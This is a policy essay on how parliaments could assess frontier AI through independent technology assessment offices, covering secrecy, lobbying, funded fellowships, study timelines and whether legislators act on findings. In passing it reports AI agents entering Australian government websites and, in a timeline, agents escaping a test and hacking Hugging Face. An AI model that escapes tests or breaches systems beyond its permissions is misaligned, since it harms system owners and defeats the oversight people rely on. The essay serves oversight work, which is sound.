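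At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon told members that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and had found no further Australian cases. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that his company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, but members had no means of checking either company's statement.

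Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in the *Guardian* the next day that the committee should have asked harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied them (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Walsh had no connection to the committee and so no duty to prepare its questions, though Duniam's complaint is understandable. A technology assessment office would have had that duty, and its staff might have suggested asking who at OpenAI knew about the breach on 12 August, or requesting the full record of what the agent did on 19 June.

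On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister released government papers that showed how long the warning had taken to move through the government, which the hearing could not show. OpenAI took 29 days to send the email, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A committee that questions only the company would miss the second delay, which parliament has the most power to correct.

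Existing frontier AI laws would probably not have revealed the breach sooner. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, California's SB 53 would have given it 15 days, until 27 August, to report it. But the law defines a critical safety incident largely by death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe, and copying files from a statistics portal is unlikely to qualify. Even if the incident did qualify, the report would have gone to the California government rather than the Australian government.

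The Australian committee's proposals address some of these gaps. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the committee's letter of 12 October to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, which recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. An expert with access to OpenAI's incident records could have raised the alarm in mid-August. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That would give Australia legal leverage over foreign developers, but only those that choose to train there, and the results would go to the agencies, not to parliament.

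OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. In its final report, the committee called for an AI safety regulator and a dedicated parliamentary committee (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, November). If the government accepts both, it could require the regulator to pass incident reports to the new committee within a fixed time. Otherwise, members may again have to wait for a minister to release the emails.

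### Secrecy, and the example of intelligence committees

Many officials and company executives would object that parliaments cannot have this kind of access because they leak. The objection is strong in some cases. OpenAI's email described an unrepaired hole in a government server, and publishing it that day would have told criminals where to look. Detailed results from a biological weapons test could show readers which questions get useful answers from a model. Developers also have trade secrets that would be very valuable to their competitors.

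Legislatures already handle more dangerous secrets than those about frontier models. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses and can require information from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, although ministers may withhold some of it. It hears most of its evidence in private and sends its reports to the prime minister before publication so that sensitive passages can be removed. In the United States, each house of Congress has an intelligence committee with its own security-cleared staff, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

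Intelligence committees can investigate an agency in depth. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee spent years investigating the CIA's treatment of detainees after the September 11 attacks, and reviewed more than six million pages of the agency's records. Their full report was about 6,700 pages long, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The investigation also showed how much such a committee depends on the agency it oversees. The staff had to read the records at a site the CIA provided, and the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the computer system.

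Secrecy can also prevent members from telling the public what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not tell the public, which found out three months later when Edward Snowden leaked agency documents. A committee that learned of a dangerous flaw in a popular model in a closed session could likewise be unable to warn the public.

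The comparison with AI is also imperfect because intelligence agencies are part of the state, depend on the legislature for funding, and have a legal duty to inform the committees. AI developers have no such duty, so a legislature that wanted the same access to a company's records would have to create one. It could get access to information the government already holds sooner. For example, the British government and the Intelligence and Security Committee could agree to add the AI Security Institute's work on national security to the committee's remit, since the law lets them extend it by a memorandum of understanding.

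Most of what an overseer needs can be published safely. Disclosing how many people took part in a trial, when a company discovered an incident, or whether it released a model against its own staff's advice would not help terrorists or competitors. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) handled a similar mix of sensitive and publishable material by writing both classified and public versions of its 1988 missile-defence report. A committee could hear evidence about prompts and unrepaired flaws in private, with two or three security-cleared specialists from an assessment office to interpret it, and publish the rest.

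The committee would also need an end date for secrecy, so that its members do not face Wyden's difficulty. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have briefed a few members privately as soon as it confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the committee could have announced the breach once the portal was safe.

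## Independence from government, companies and party majorities

A body that obtained a developer's full test results would be of little use to legislators if someone could stop it from publishing them. Premise 4, that a standing body can stay independent, covers independence from the executive, the companies it assesses, and the majority in its own parliament. A body can be independent of one of these but not another. OTA could refuse the Pentagon's 1984 request to withdraw a paper because the executive had no control over its director or funds, but a new majority in Congress closed it in 1995. The UK AI Security Institute was set up without a vote in Parliament, and a hostile select committee cannot close it. However, a minister can close it, and developers can refuse to let it test their next model.

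Outsiders can influence a body mainly by appointing its head, paying for it, choosing its questions or blocking its reports.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who can block a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Board of legislators | Congress | Committee chairs, the board, the director | The board |
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Congress and the GAO itself | The Comptroller General |
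| OPECST | Its own members | Parliament | Committees, leaders of both chambers, its members | A majority of its members |
| TAB | The institute that runs it | The Bundestag | All parliamentary groups | Any group, in principle |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | The government | The government |

### The executive

The GAO works for Congress, but the president nominates its head, the Comptroller General. Congress designed the post to make that power hard to exploit. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the term lasts 15 years and cannot be renewed, and only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing a reason listed in the law. These protections are weakest when the post is vacant. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, while the GAO was in dispute with the administration over impounded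 funds. A president who wanted to avoid such disputes could nominate somebody unlikely to pursue them, and that person would be responsible for STAA's reports on AI until the 2040s.

Who decides what an office studies can matter as much to its independence as who appoints its head. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. There were arguments for the change, but Parliament had no say in it.

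Government funding is less of a threat to an office's independence when the government doesn't choose what the office studies. The Dutch education and science ministry funds the Rathenau Instituut, but the institute's board picks the subjects. To stop one study, a minister would have to threaten the whole grant, and people would notice.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Companies seldom fund a parliamentary office or appoint anyone to it. They have more influence over the legislators who set its budget and choose its questions. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older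 technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 large companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. That is nearly as much as OTA's last annual budget, adjusted for inflation. The total covers all their lobbying, including on matters unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from lobbying on AI alone in 2025, a record.

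Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 lobbyists for 535 members. In Brussels, Google, Apple and Amazon each meet officials of the European Parliament and the Commission more often than any single European company does, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

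Lobbyists also offer legislators' staff the technical education that a technology assessment office might provide. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. Some of the aides worked for members with leading roles on AI. They may well have learned something useful, but they learned it from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

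Some AI money supports regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards as well as export controls in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the 2026 elections, AI interests funded rival campaign groups, and a researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that the conflict mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. An office may therefore face pressure from several directions. A harsh report on one developer does not prove that the office is independent if the criticism came from that developer's main competitor.

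### Pay, and whom an office can hire

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and Transformer notes that Congress could not match the salaries and shares those companies offer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, while a member of Congress earns $174,000.

The British government dealt with the same problem by exempting the AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. The institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000, about half of it an allowance on top of the grade's ordinary salary. This is well below what leading developers pay, but it has been enough for the institute to recruit from them. Parliamentary offices generally have no such exemption. The closest proposal in Congress is the biotechnology commission's draft bill for STAA, which would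 let the GAO hire AI specialists outside the usual rules.

How much industry experience matters depends on the work. A good statistician who had never worked for a developer could have found the flaws that Harald König identified for the Bundestag. An outsider would find it harder to know which tests a company could have run but didn't, or how engineers usually get round a model's safeguards. An office probably needs a few people with that experience, and most of them will have gained it at a company the office has to assess.

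### Technologists on loan to Congress

Fellowships have brought technical people into Congress without Congress paying for them. A nonprofit chooses a technologist, pays their salary and places them in a member's or committee's office, usually for about a year. TechCongress, one of the main programmes, reports in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) that it had placed 130 fellows by December 2025 and that 35 of them had become congressional staff.

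The best-known dispute concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces Horizon's $2.9 million in seed money to Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. The couple's other foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy is a major supporter of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members think badly managed AI could be catastrophic and want strict controls on chip exports to China. The newspaper notes that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced a bill restricting chip sales.

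Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group that publishes POGO's lobbying figures, instead accuses the AI industry of placing its own people in Congress, where they may write the laws that govern it. He calls this a conflict of interest. The earlier criticism is about donors who fear AI, while Stretton's is about companies that sell it. The two overlap in Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic.

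Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology, and lets the host office direct their work. Its founder had said much the same in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The *Examiner* counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The *Examiner* did not establish that the fellow had any part in Banks's bill, and Banks's office did not answer the question. A senator already worried about China could have written such a bill without help.

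Still, a funder can influence policy without instructing anyone. If it pays for 50 people who take a particular danger seriously, some of them will rise to positions where their views affect policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends the programme to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. This counters the fear that fellows will go straight back to industry, but it makes who selected them more important.

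Corporate money raises a simpler problem. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that in 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the funds for a group of AI specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Congress. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals paid the rest, so no specialist depended on one company. But all five companies had an interest in the laws the specialists might be advising on.

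TechCongress has stricter rules. Its *About us* page states that it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, that no funder supplies more than a quarter of its budget, and that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where they work. These rules make it hard for any one donor to steer the programme. According to Siegel Family Endowment (2023), TechCongress also places equal numbers of fellows with Democrats and Republicans, and tries to include a range of political views in each group. All of these rules would be worth copying for any office that accepts staff paid by another organisation.

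Kosar thinks fellowships do good, but asks in Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" when "the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Another option is to train the staff Congress already has, as Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy does through its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*. Trained aides will not be able to check a developer's experiments, but their jobs do not depend on a donor.

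### Rules on conflicts of interest

Existing bodies have rules for experts with something to gain. The US National Academies normally keep people with a relevant conflict of interest, usually financial, off a study committee. They treat a strong opinion as a bias rather than a conflict, and may appoint people who have one and balance them with others. The GAO applies a similar test to the experts it invites to meetings for its technology assessments. The Senate requires outside-funded fellows who stay longer than 90 days to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct.

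The most obvious problem with recruits from AI companies is that they may own shares worth far more than a public salary. When the British government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

Future jobs are harder to regulate. US criminal law bars well-paid former staff of congressional agencies, among which it still names OTA, from lobbying their old office for a year. It does not stop them from joining a developer immediately. H.R. 10946, the bill to revive OTA, would add to the difficulty by letting the office borrow engineers who are on leave from their companies and have jobs to return to. The office could bar an engineer from assessing their own company, but there are so few frontier developers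 that any other one they assessed would be a competitor of that company.

An office could still use these people safely for part of its work. A borrowed engineer could explain how developers usually test a model for cyberattack skills and what a careful test would include, and a permanent employee could then decide whether a particular company had met that standard. A panel of critics, like those OTA assembled, could challenge the result. Former company employees who left over safety concerns, like those who testified at Westminster, would be useful members, though they have strong views. Everyone with experience in the industry has opinions about it, but an office can make sure that no single employee's opinion decides a report.

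### What has survived a change of majority

The US Office of Technology Assessment was established by statute and had a board split evenly between the parties. It survived changes in Senate control in 1981 and 1987, but not the Republican victory in the House in 1994. The board had no power over the budget, and Congress could stop funding the office without repealing the law.

Denmark's parliament gave its technology assessment body, the Board of Technology, a statutory basis in 1995. The new government formed after the 2011 election ended the board's grant in its first budget, and the board became a private foundation in 2012. Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations also had a statutory basis, but lost most of its independence after the parliamentary majority changed.

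A law created France's OPECST in 1983, and the office survived six switches between left and right control of the National Assembly from 1986 to 2012. Its composition probably protected it more than the law did. Members of all the main parties sit on it, so closing it would take posts away from both sides.

TAB operates under a clause in the Bundestag's rules of procedure and successive five-year contracts, without a statute of its own. A normal parliamentary term lasts four years, so a new Bundestag usually inherits an office that is already under contract. Every parliamentary group also has a say in TAB's subjects and reports, which gives opposition parties a reason to keep it when they return to government. But these safeguards have been tested little, because only one election since 1990, that of 1998, has replaced every party in government at once. Britain's POST has been through three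 complete changes of government, in 1997, 2010 and 2024.

These few cases suggest that offices last longer when members of several parties benefit from them, and that a legal text alone adds little. The cases do not show that such an office would survive a serious clash over frontier AI, because OPECST, TAB and POST have mostly written reports that governments had little reason to resent.

Control of Congress will change again in January 2027, when Democrats take over, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The article, published two days after the election, shows that Chamber of Progress, a coalition with funding from technology companies, was already making its case to the incoming Congress. The new majority might make it easier to revive OTA. But if Democrats created the office with only one or two Republican votes, the next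 Republican majority could treat it as a Democratic project and close it, so its sponsors have good reason to wait until more Republicans support it.

### Independence can cost an office its audience

Politicians may stop caring about a body that keeps them at a distance. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks this happened to OTA. Graves and Schuman call OTA the most politically vulnerable of Congress's agencies in 1995, partly because its only real constituency was the committees, which the new majority was also cutting. Denmark's Board of Technology was best known for conferences where citizen panels questioned experts. These conferences made it famous among specialists abroad but gave members of parliament little reason to defend its grant.

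The objection is a good one against an office that chooses all its own subjects and reports to nobody in particular, but it is weaker against one that lets politicians choose most of the questions while its staff control the answers, as OTA largely did under John Gibbons. Graves and Schuman want a new office to be more accessible to ordinary members than OTA was, and its director to have more power relative to the board. The two changes are compatible, because a member who has asked for a study has a stake in the office but no control over its findings.

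Politicians should not choose every question that an office studies about frontier AI. A majority that relied on one developer for jobs or defence contracts could avoid asking about that developer. An office could reserve perhaps a fifth of its staff time for subjects its director chooses, and the director could publish without a board vote. Board members who disagreed with a report could attach a dissent, as members of congressional committees already do.

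## Whether findings arrive in time and are acted on

An office that is free to publish may still publish after the vote, or publish in time but have nobody use its report. Premise 5 is that a standing body can report in time, and premise 6 is that legislators will act on what it reports. Premise 6 partly depends on premise 5, because members seldom act on advice about a decision they have already made.

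### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology, which Chesterman (2023) applies to AI. Early on, legislators could still control a technology, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are visible, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a parliament could easily have kept chatbots out of schools in 2022, but it would have had to guess how they would affect pupils' learning. Once teachers and pupils rely on chatbots, a parliament can study those effects, but a ban would disrupt teachers' and pupils' routines.

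Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it develops rapidly, is hard to inspect, and spreads across many sectors at once. That seems broadly right for frontier AI, with two qualifications. First, Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* points out that a technology's developers may be the only ones who know its likely consequences, so a law that gave legislators some of that knowledge would let them act earlier. Second, a company can withdraw or retrain a model on its own servers within days, although it cannot recall an open-weight model that others have downloaded. A hospital or government department that has reorganised its work around the model will find it much harder to change.

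Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature could follow this advice by passing a modest reporting rule with a fixed review date, without waiting for proof of harm.

### How long a study takes

A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took one to two years, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* gives the average as 18 months. European offices work at a similar pace. OPECST took about 16 months to produce its 2024 report on AI, and TAB spent 19 months on AI and biological weapons. Short products are much quicker; a GAO Spotlight, for example, takes about three months.

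Even research that takes three months can arrive too late. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, contrasts research that takes years with the weeks or months in which a policymaker can push for a change. For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 157 MPs, peers and staff. One peer told them that somebody might propose an amendment the evening before a debate, and that the peer had to say the next day whether the party supported it.

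No office could complete a study overnight, but a permanent one might already have the answer if its staff had worked on the subject for a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that OTA also informed Congress through testimony, briefings, working papers and informal conversations, so members could use some of a study's findings before it was published.

### A two-year study begun in December 2024

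Suppose a parliament had asked its technology assessment office in December 2024 for a full assessment of frontier AI, due in December 2026. The staff would have begun by studying models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists some of the events that would have made their first draft out of date.

| Date | Event | What it would have overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, which solves about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | A benchmark on which earlier models had solved under 2 per cent |
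| January 2025 | President Trump revokes an order under which developers had to report safety tests to the US government | The account of federal rules |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model | Any assumption that only a few American companies could build such models |
| August 2025 | EU duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply | The account of what developers must disclose in Europe |
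| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | The statement that no US state had a law on frontier AI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | The 49 per cent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 13 months earlier |
| April 2026 | Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview | Test results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, themselves added during the study |
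| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face | Any passage that treated such an escape as hypothetical |

The staff could have kept revising, as Harald König did with TAB's report on biological weapons, which drew on Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, published the month the project ended. But each revision needs checking, and a panel of critics that had approved a chapter in the spring of 2026 could not have considered the events of July.

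Other findings would have stayed accurate. In December 2024 the staff could have written that British testing of unreleased models depended on the companies' goodwill, and a Commons committee was still making that point in 2026. They could have added that developers often leave out the details needed to judge a safety test, as König found 16 months later. They could also have noted that the law does not settle who is liable when an agent acts alone, as experts told the Finnish committee in 2026. The practical difficulty of making a biological weapon would not have changed much either.

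An assessment of frontier AI stays useful longer if its main chapters deal with evidence, access and responsibility, and a separate chapter covers what current models can do. Representative Rush Holt remarked in 2006 that many reports by the US Office of Technology Assessment were still useful, more than a decade after the office closed.

### Ways to report sooner

Short notes, such as the GAO's Spotlights, are the simplest remedy for late reports, but they can usually only summarise what others have found. If all the published evidence comes from developers, a two-page note will rely entirely on their evidence.

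Scheduled updates suit the chapter on capabilities. Austria's technology assessment institute revised its brief on language models after 18 months, and the *International AI Safety Report* had two short updates between its first and second editions. An office might revise its capabilities chapter every three months and its legal chapter once a year. These revisions take staff away from new studies, and members may not notice a fourth version unless somebody tells them what has changed.

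An office and a committee can also agree in advance on events that will trigger a study. California has long had a similar arrangement for health insurance. When a bill would make insurers cover a new treatment, the legislature can send it to the California Health Benefits Review Program, which normally has 60 days to analyse the medical evidence and the cost. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports that all the legislators interviewed saw setting up and expanding independent research agencies of this type as the most effective and feasible way to improve their use of evidence.

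For frontier AI, the trigger could be a serious incident, the release of a model that its developer considers dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, or a missed reporting deadline. The office might then have ten days to brief members. A benchmark score would be a poor trigger, since o3's result on FrontierMath came only about six weeks after the benchmark was released. Triggers also depend on somebody reporting the event. In the Medicare case, the ten days would have started only when OpenAI told the Australian government, 29 days after its staff had recorded the breach.

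AI could speed up some of the work. Finland's Committee for the Future has used it in its technology rankings, and De Vrieze describes tools in the French National Assembly that model the fiscal and social effects of bills. An office could have a language model read every safety report that the leading developers published in a year and mark each test for which the number of participants is missing. Staff would then check the marked passages and a sample of the rest. De Vrieze warns that such tools invent facts and can leave a parliament dependent on outside suppliers, and insists that members be able to find out how a tool reached its conclusion. The supplier might also be the company under examination, so the office would be wise to repeat the exercise with a competitor's model or an open-weight one run on its own computers.

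No software speeds up the stages at which an office waits for politicians, as TAB did after the German election of 2025.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Speed alone does not get advice used. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reached decision-makers in water management, farming, fisheries and the forecasting of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather. They found that it needed three qualities:

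- **Salience** means that the information is relevant to a choice the decision-maker actually faces. Information that comes too early or too late lacks salience, however good it is.
- **Credibility** means that the decision-maker believes it meets scientific standards. People who cannot check the science tend to judge who took part and which organisation produced it.
- **Legitimacy** means that the decision-maker considers the process fair and believes that it took account of different interests and values.

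Each quality has to reach a minimum, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review of the 1990s, answered questions that interested its scientists but not the governments it was meant for, which largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care to be scientifically credible, but participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy in its early years because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

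Improving one quality of a report often damages another. Suppose an office is preparing a report on whether frontier models help criminals attack hospitals. If members of the health committee choose the questions, the report will probably be more useful to them, but opponents can claim that politicians steered the science. Keeping politicians away would protect the office's credibility, but the report may then not answer the questions members have. Inviting hospitals, unions, developers and civil liberties groups would make the process fairer, but a report that tried to address all their concerns might no longer help anyone decide how to vote on a particular clause. Borrowing engineers from a developer would add expertise but could make critics of the industry reject the whole assessment.

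Cash and colleagues also found that the qualities can reinforce one another. A request signed by the senior members of both parties, as OTA preferred, makes a study both more relevant and more legitimate. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Erica Goldman recommends "boundary spanning", in which people follow both research and politics and judge which evidence would be useful and when. A small office could give the job to one person who attends the committee's private meetings and knows which bills are coming.

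### What studies of legislators have found

The theory comes mostly from environmental policy, but researchers have since studied legislatures directly. In Kenny and colleagues' British study, 88 people ranked the factors that decide whether they read or use a piece of research. Overall, the credibility of the source came first and relevance second. The 22 MPs among them ranked the credibility of the source third, the importance of the issue to their constituency fifth, and the credibility of the methods tenth. None of the 11 MPs who answered a question about time said they had enough to find and use research. These are small numbers for a house of 650, and several of the researchers worked at POST. Still, the results suggest that few MPs would notice by themselves that a safety test had too few participants, and that they are more likely to rely on an office they trust to tell them.

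The interviews also showed when research has the most influence. Evidence that arrives at the start of a select committee's inquiry can shape its terms of reference. One MP thought the most important meeting was the one where members agree on the report's outline, before the clerks start drafting. By the time a bill reaches its committee stage, the parties have usually settled their positions.

For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional aides who worked on energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. They distinguished "strategic" use of science, which supports a position the office already holds, from "substantive" use, which helps it reach one. The aides considered science relevant to more than 90 per cent of their issues, according to Issues in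 Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, but they mostly used it strategically.

*Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024) reports that the fellows' ratio of strategic to substantive use of science was almost identical to that of the aides, although the researchers had expected people with scientific training to make more substantive use of it. The fellows found scientific information easier to obtain and understand, but their employers had often already made up their minds. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* adds that 58 per cent of fellows said other considerations outweighed the science. This is a serious problem for premise 6 because it suggests that hiring experts does not by itself change what a legislature does with expertise. Energy policy is unusually partisan, however,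 and members may be more open to evidence on parts of frontier AI where the parties have not yet taken sides.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from an experiment with 96 congressional offices during the Congress that began in 2019. Some offices, chosen at random, received help with child and family policy. Project staff asked them what they needed, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The other offices received only publicly available material. Over the next six months, 23 per cent more of the assisted offices than of the others introduced a child or family bill that referred to research.

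The assisted offices also placed 7 per cent more value on research as a way of understanding issues, but no more on using it directly to make policy. The team that ran the scheme also evaluated it, and counted a bill as using research even if it only called for a study. Bills that are introduced also may not become law. But the researchers assigned the help at random, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen because the assisted offices were already more interested in science. The lesson for a technology assessment office is to ask members what they need before writing anything.

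The parties may still read different science. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from politically aligned think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee as when Republicans did. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both sides, less than half the share the researchers would expect if party made no difference. Some citations may come from witnesses rather than members, so these figures are better evidence of which science reaches Congress than of which science persuades its members.

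*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) reports, in a follow-up limited to papers with at least two citations, that the papers both parties cite tend to be older and are less often preprints (papers released before peer review). In computer science, the overlap was 20 to 25 per cent of the expected rate. Much of the evidence on frontier AI consists of recent preprints and company reports, so the two parties are unlikely to have read the same things before a hearing. A short brief from an office that both trust could at least give them a common starting point.

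### From a speech to a change of conduct

"Use" covers very different things. Take König's finding that Anthropic did not give the statistical significance of some test results. A legislator could use it in four ways:

1. **In a speech.** The member quotes the finding to show that companies' claims deserve caution. The public may learn something, but nobody has to respond.
2. **In a question to a minister.** The member asks whether the government has seen the missing figures. The minister has to take a position that others can check later.
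3. **In an amendment.** The member proposes that developers publish the number of participants and the statistical significance of every such test. Even if the amendment fails, the government has to explain why it opposes it.
4. **To change conduct.** The company begins to publish the figures, or the government refuses to buy models from companies that don't.

Most of the uses that congressional aides described to Akerlof and colleagues were communication, such as speeches, hearings and press releases. The Finnish study of plenary speeches also measured communication, while the trial by Crowley and colleagues examined the text of bills. None of these studies traced a finding to a change in conduct, which matters most for oversight and is the hardest effect to attribute to a single report.

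### Making governments answer

Parliamentary procedure can make a government respond to a finding. In Britain, ministers are expected by convention to reply to a select committee's report within two months. There is no penalty for an empty answer, but the reply is public and commits the government to a position.

Parliaments use follow-up hearings to check whether the government did what it promised. A special House of Lords committee on AI reported in 2018 and then disbanded, as such committees do. Two years later, the Lords' Liaison Committee took new evidence on what ministers had done in response and published its own conclusions. The European Parliament's special committee on AI would have benefited from similar follow-up.

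The GAO has the most thorough tracking system. A federal agency that receives a GAO recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress how it is responding. The GAO lists each recommendation publicly as open or closed, and agencies typically carry out roughly three-quarters of them within four years. But the system doesn't cover the GAO's technology assessments, which contain policy options rather than recommendations, so no agency has to respond to its November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity. A committee could fix that by adopting one of the options as its own request and writing to the responsible agency.

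The Scottish Parliament has had a success with AI, though not frontier AI. In February 2020 its sub-committee on policing reported that there was no justification for Police Scotland to invest in live facial recognition, which identifies people in a crowd as cameras film them. The force, which had included the technology in its long-term strategy, replied that it would put its plans on hold and consult the public first. The committee's task was easier because it was dealing with one public body that answers to the Scottish Parliament, and with a system that nobody had yet bought. It therefore acted at the point in Collingridge's dilemma when changing course is still easy.

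The House of Commons had less success with AI in general. In August 2023 its Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to announce an AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan to introduce. The speech did not include one, and in its reply to the committee the government defended its reliance on existing regulators. The procedure worked as designed, since ministers answered in public, but they had no duty to agree. The Finnish resolutions that some ministries had never heard of failed at an earlier stage.

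None of these procedures binds a company, but a committee can keep a public list of what executives promise at hearings and invite them back. For example, to test Jason Kwon's assurance that OpenAI had learned to inform people sooner, members could ask the company six months later for the dates on which it discovered each new incident and told the affected organisation. An assessment office could draft that request in an afternoon and, where the affected organisation was a public body, check the notification date against that body's records.
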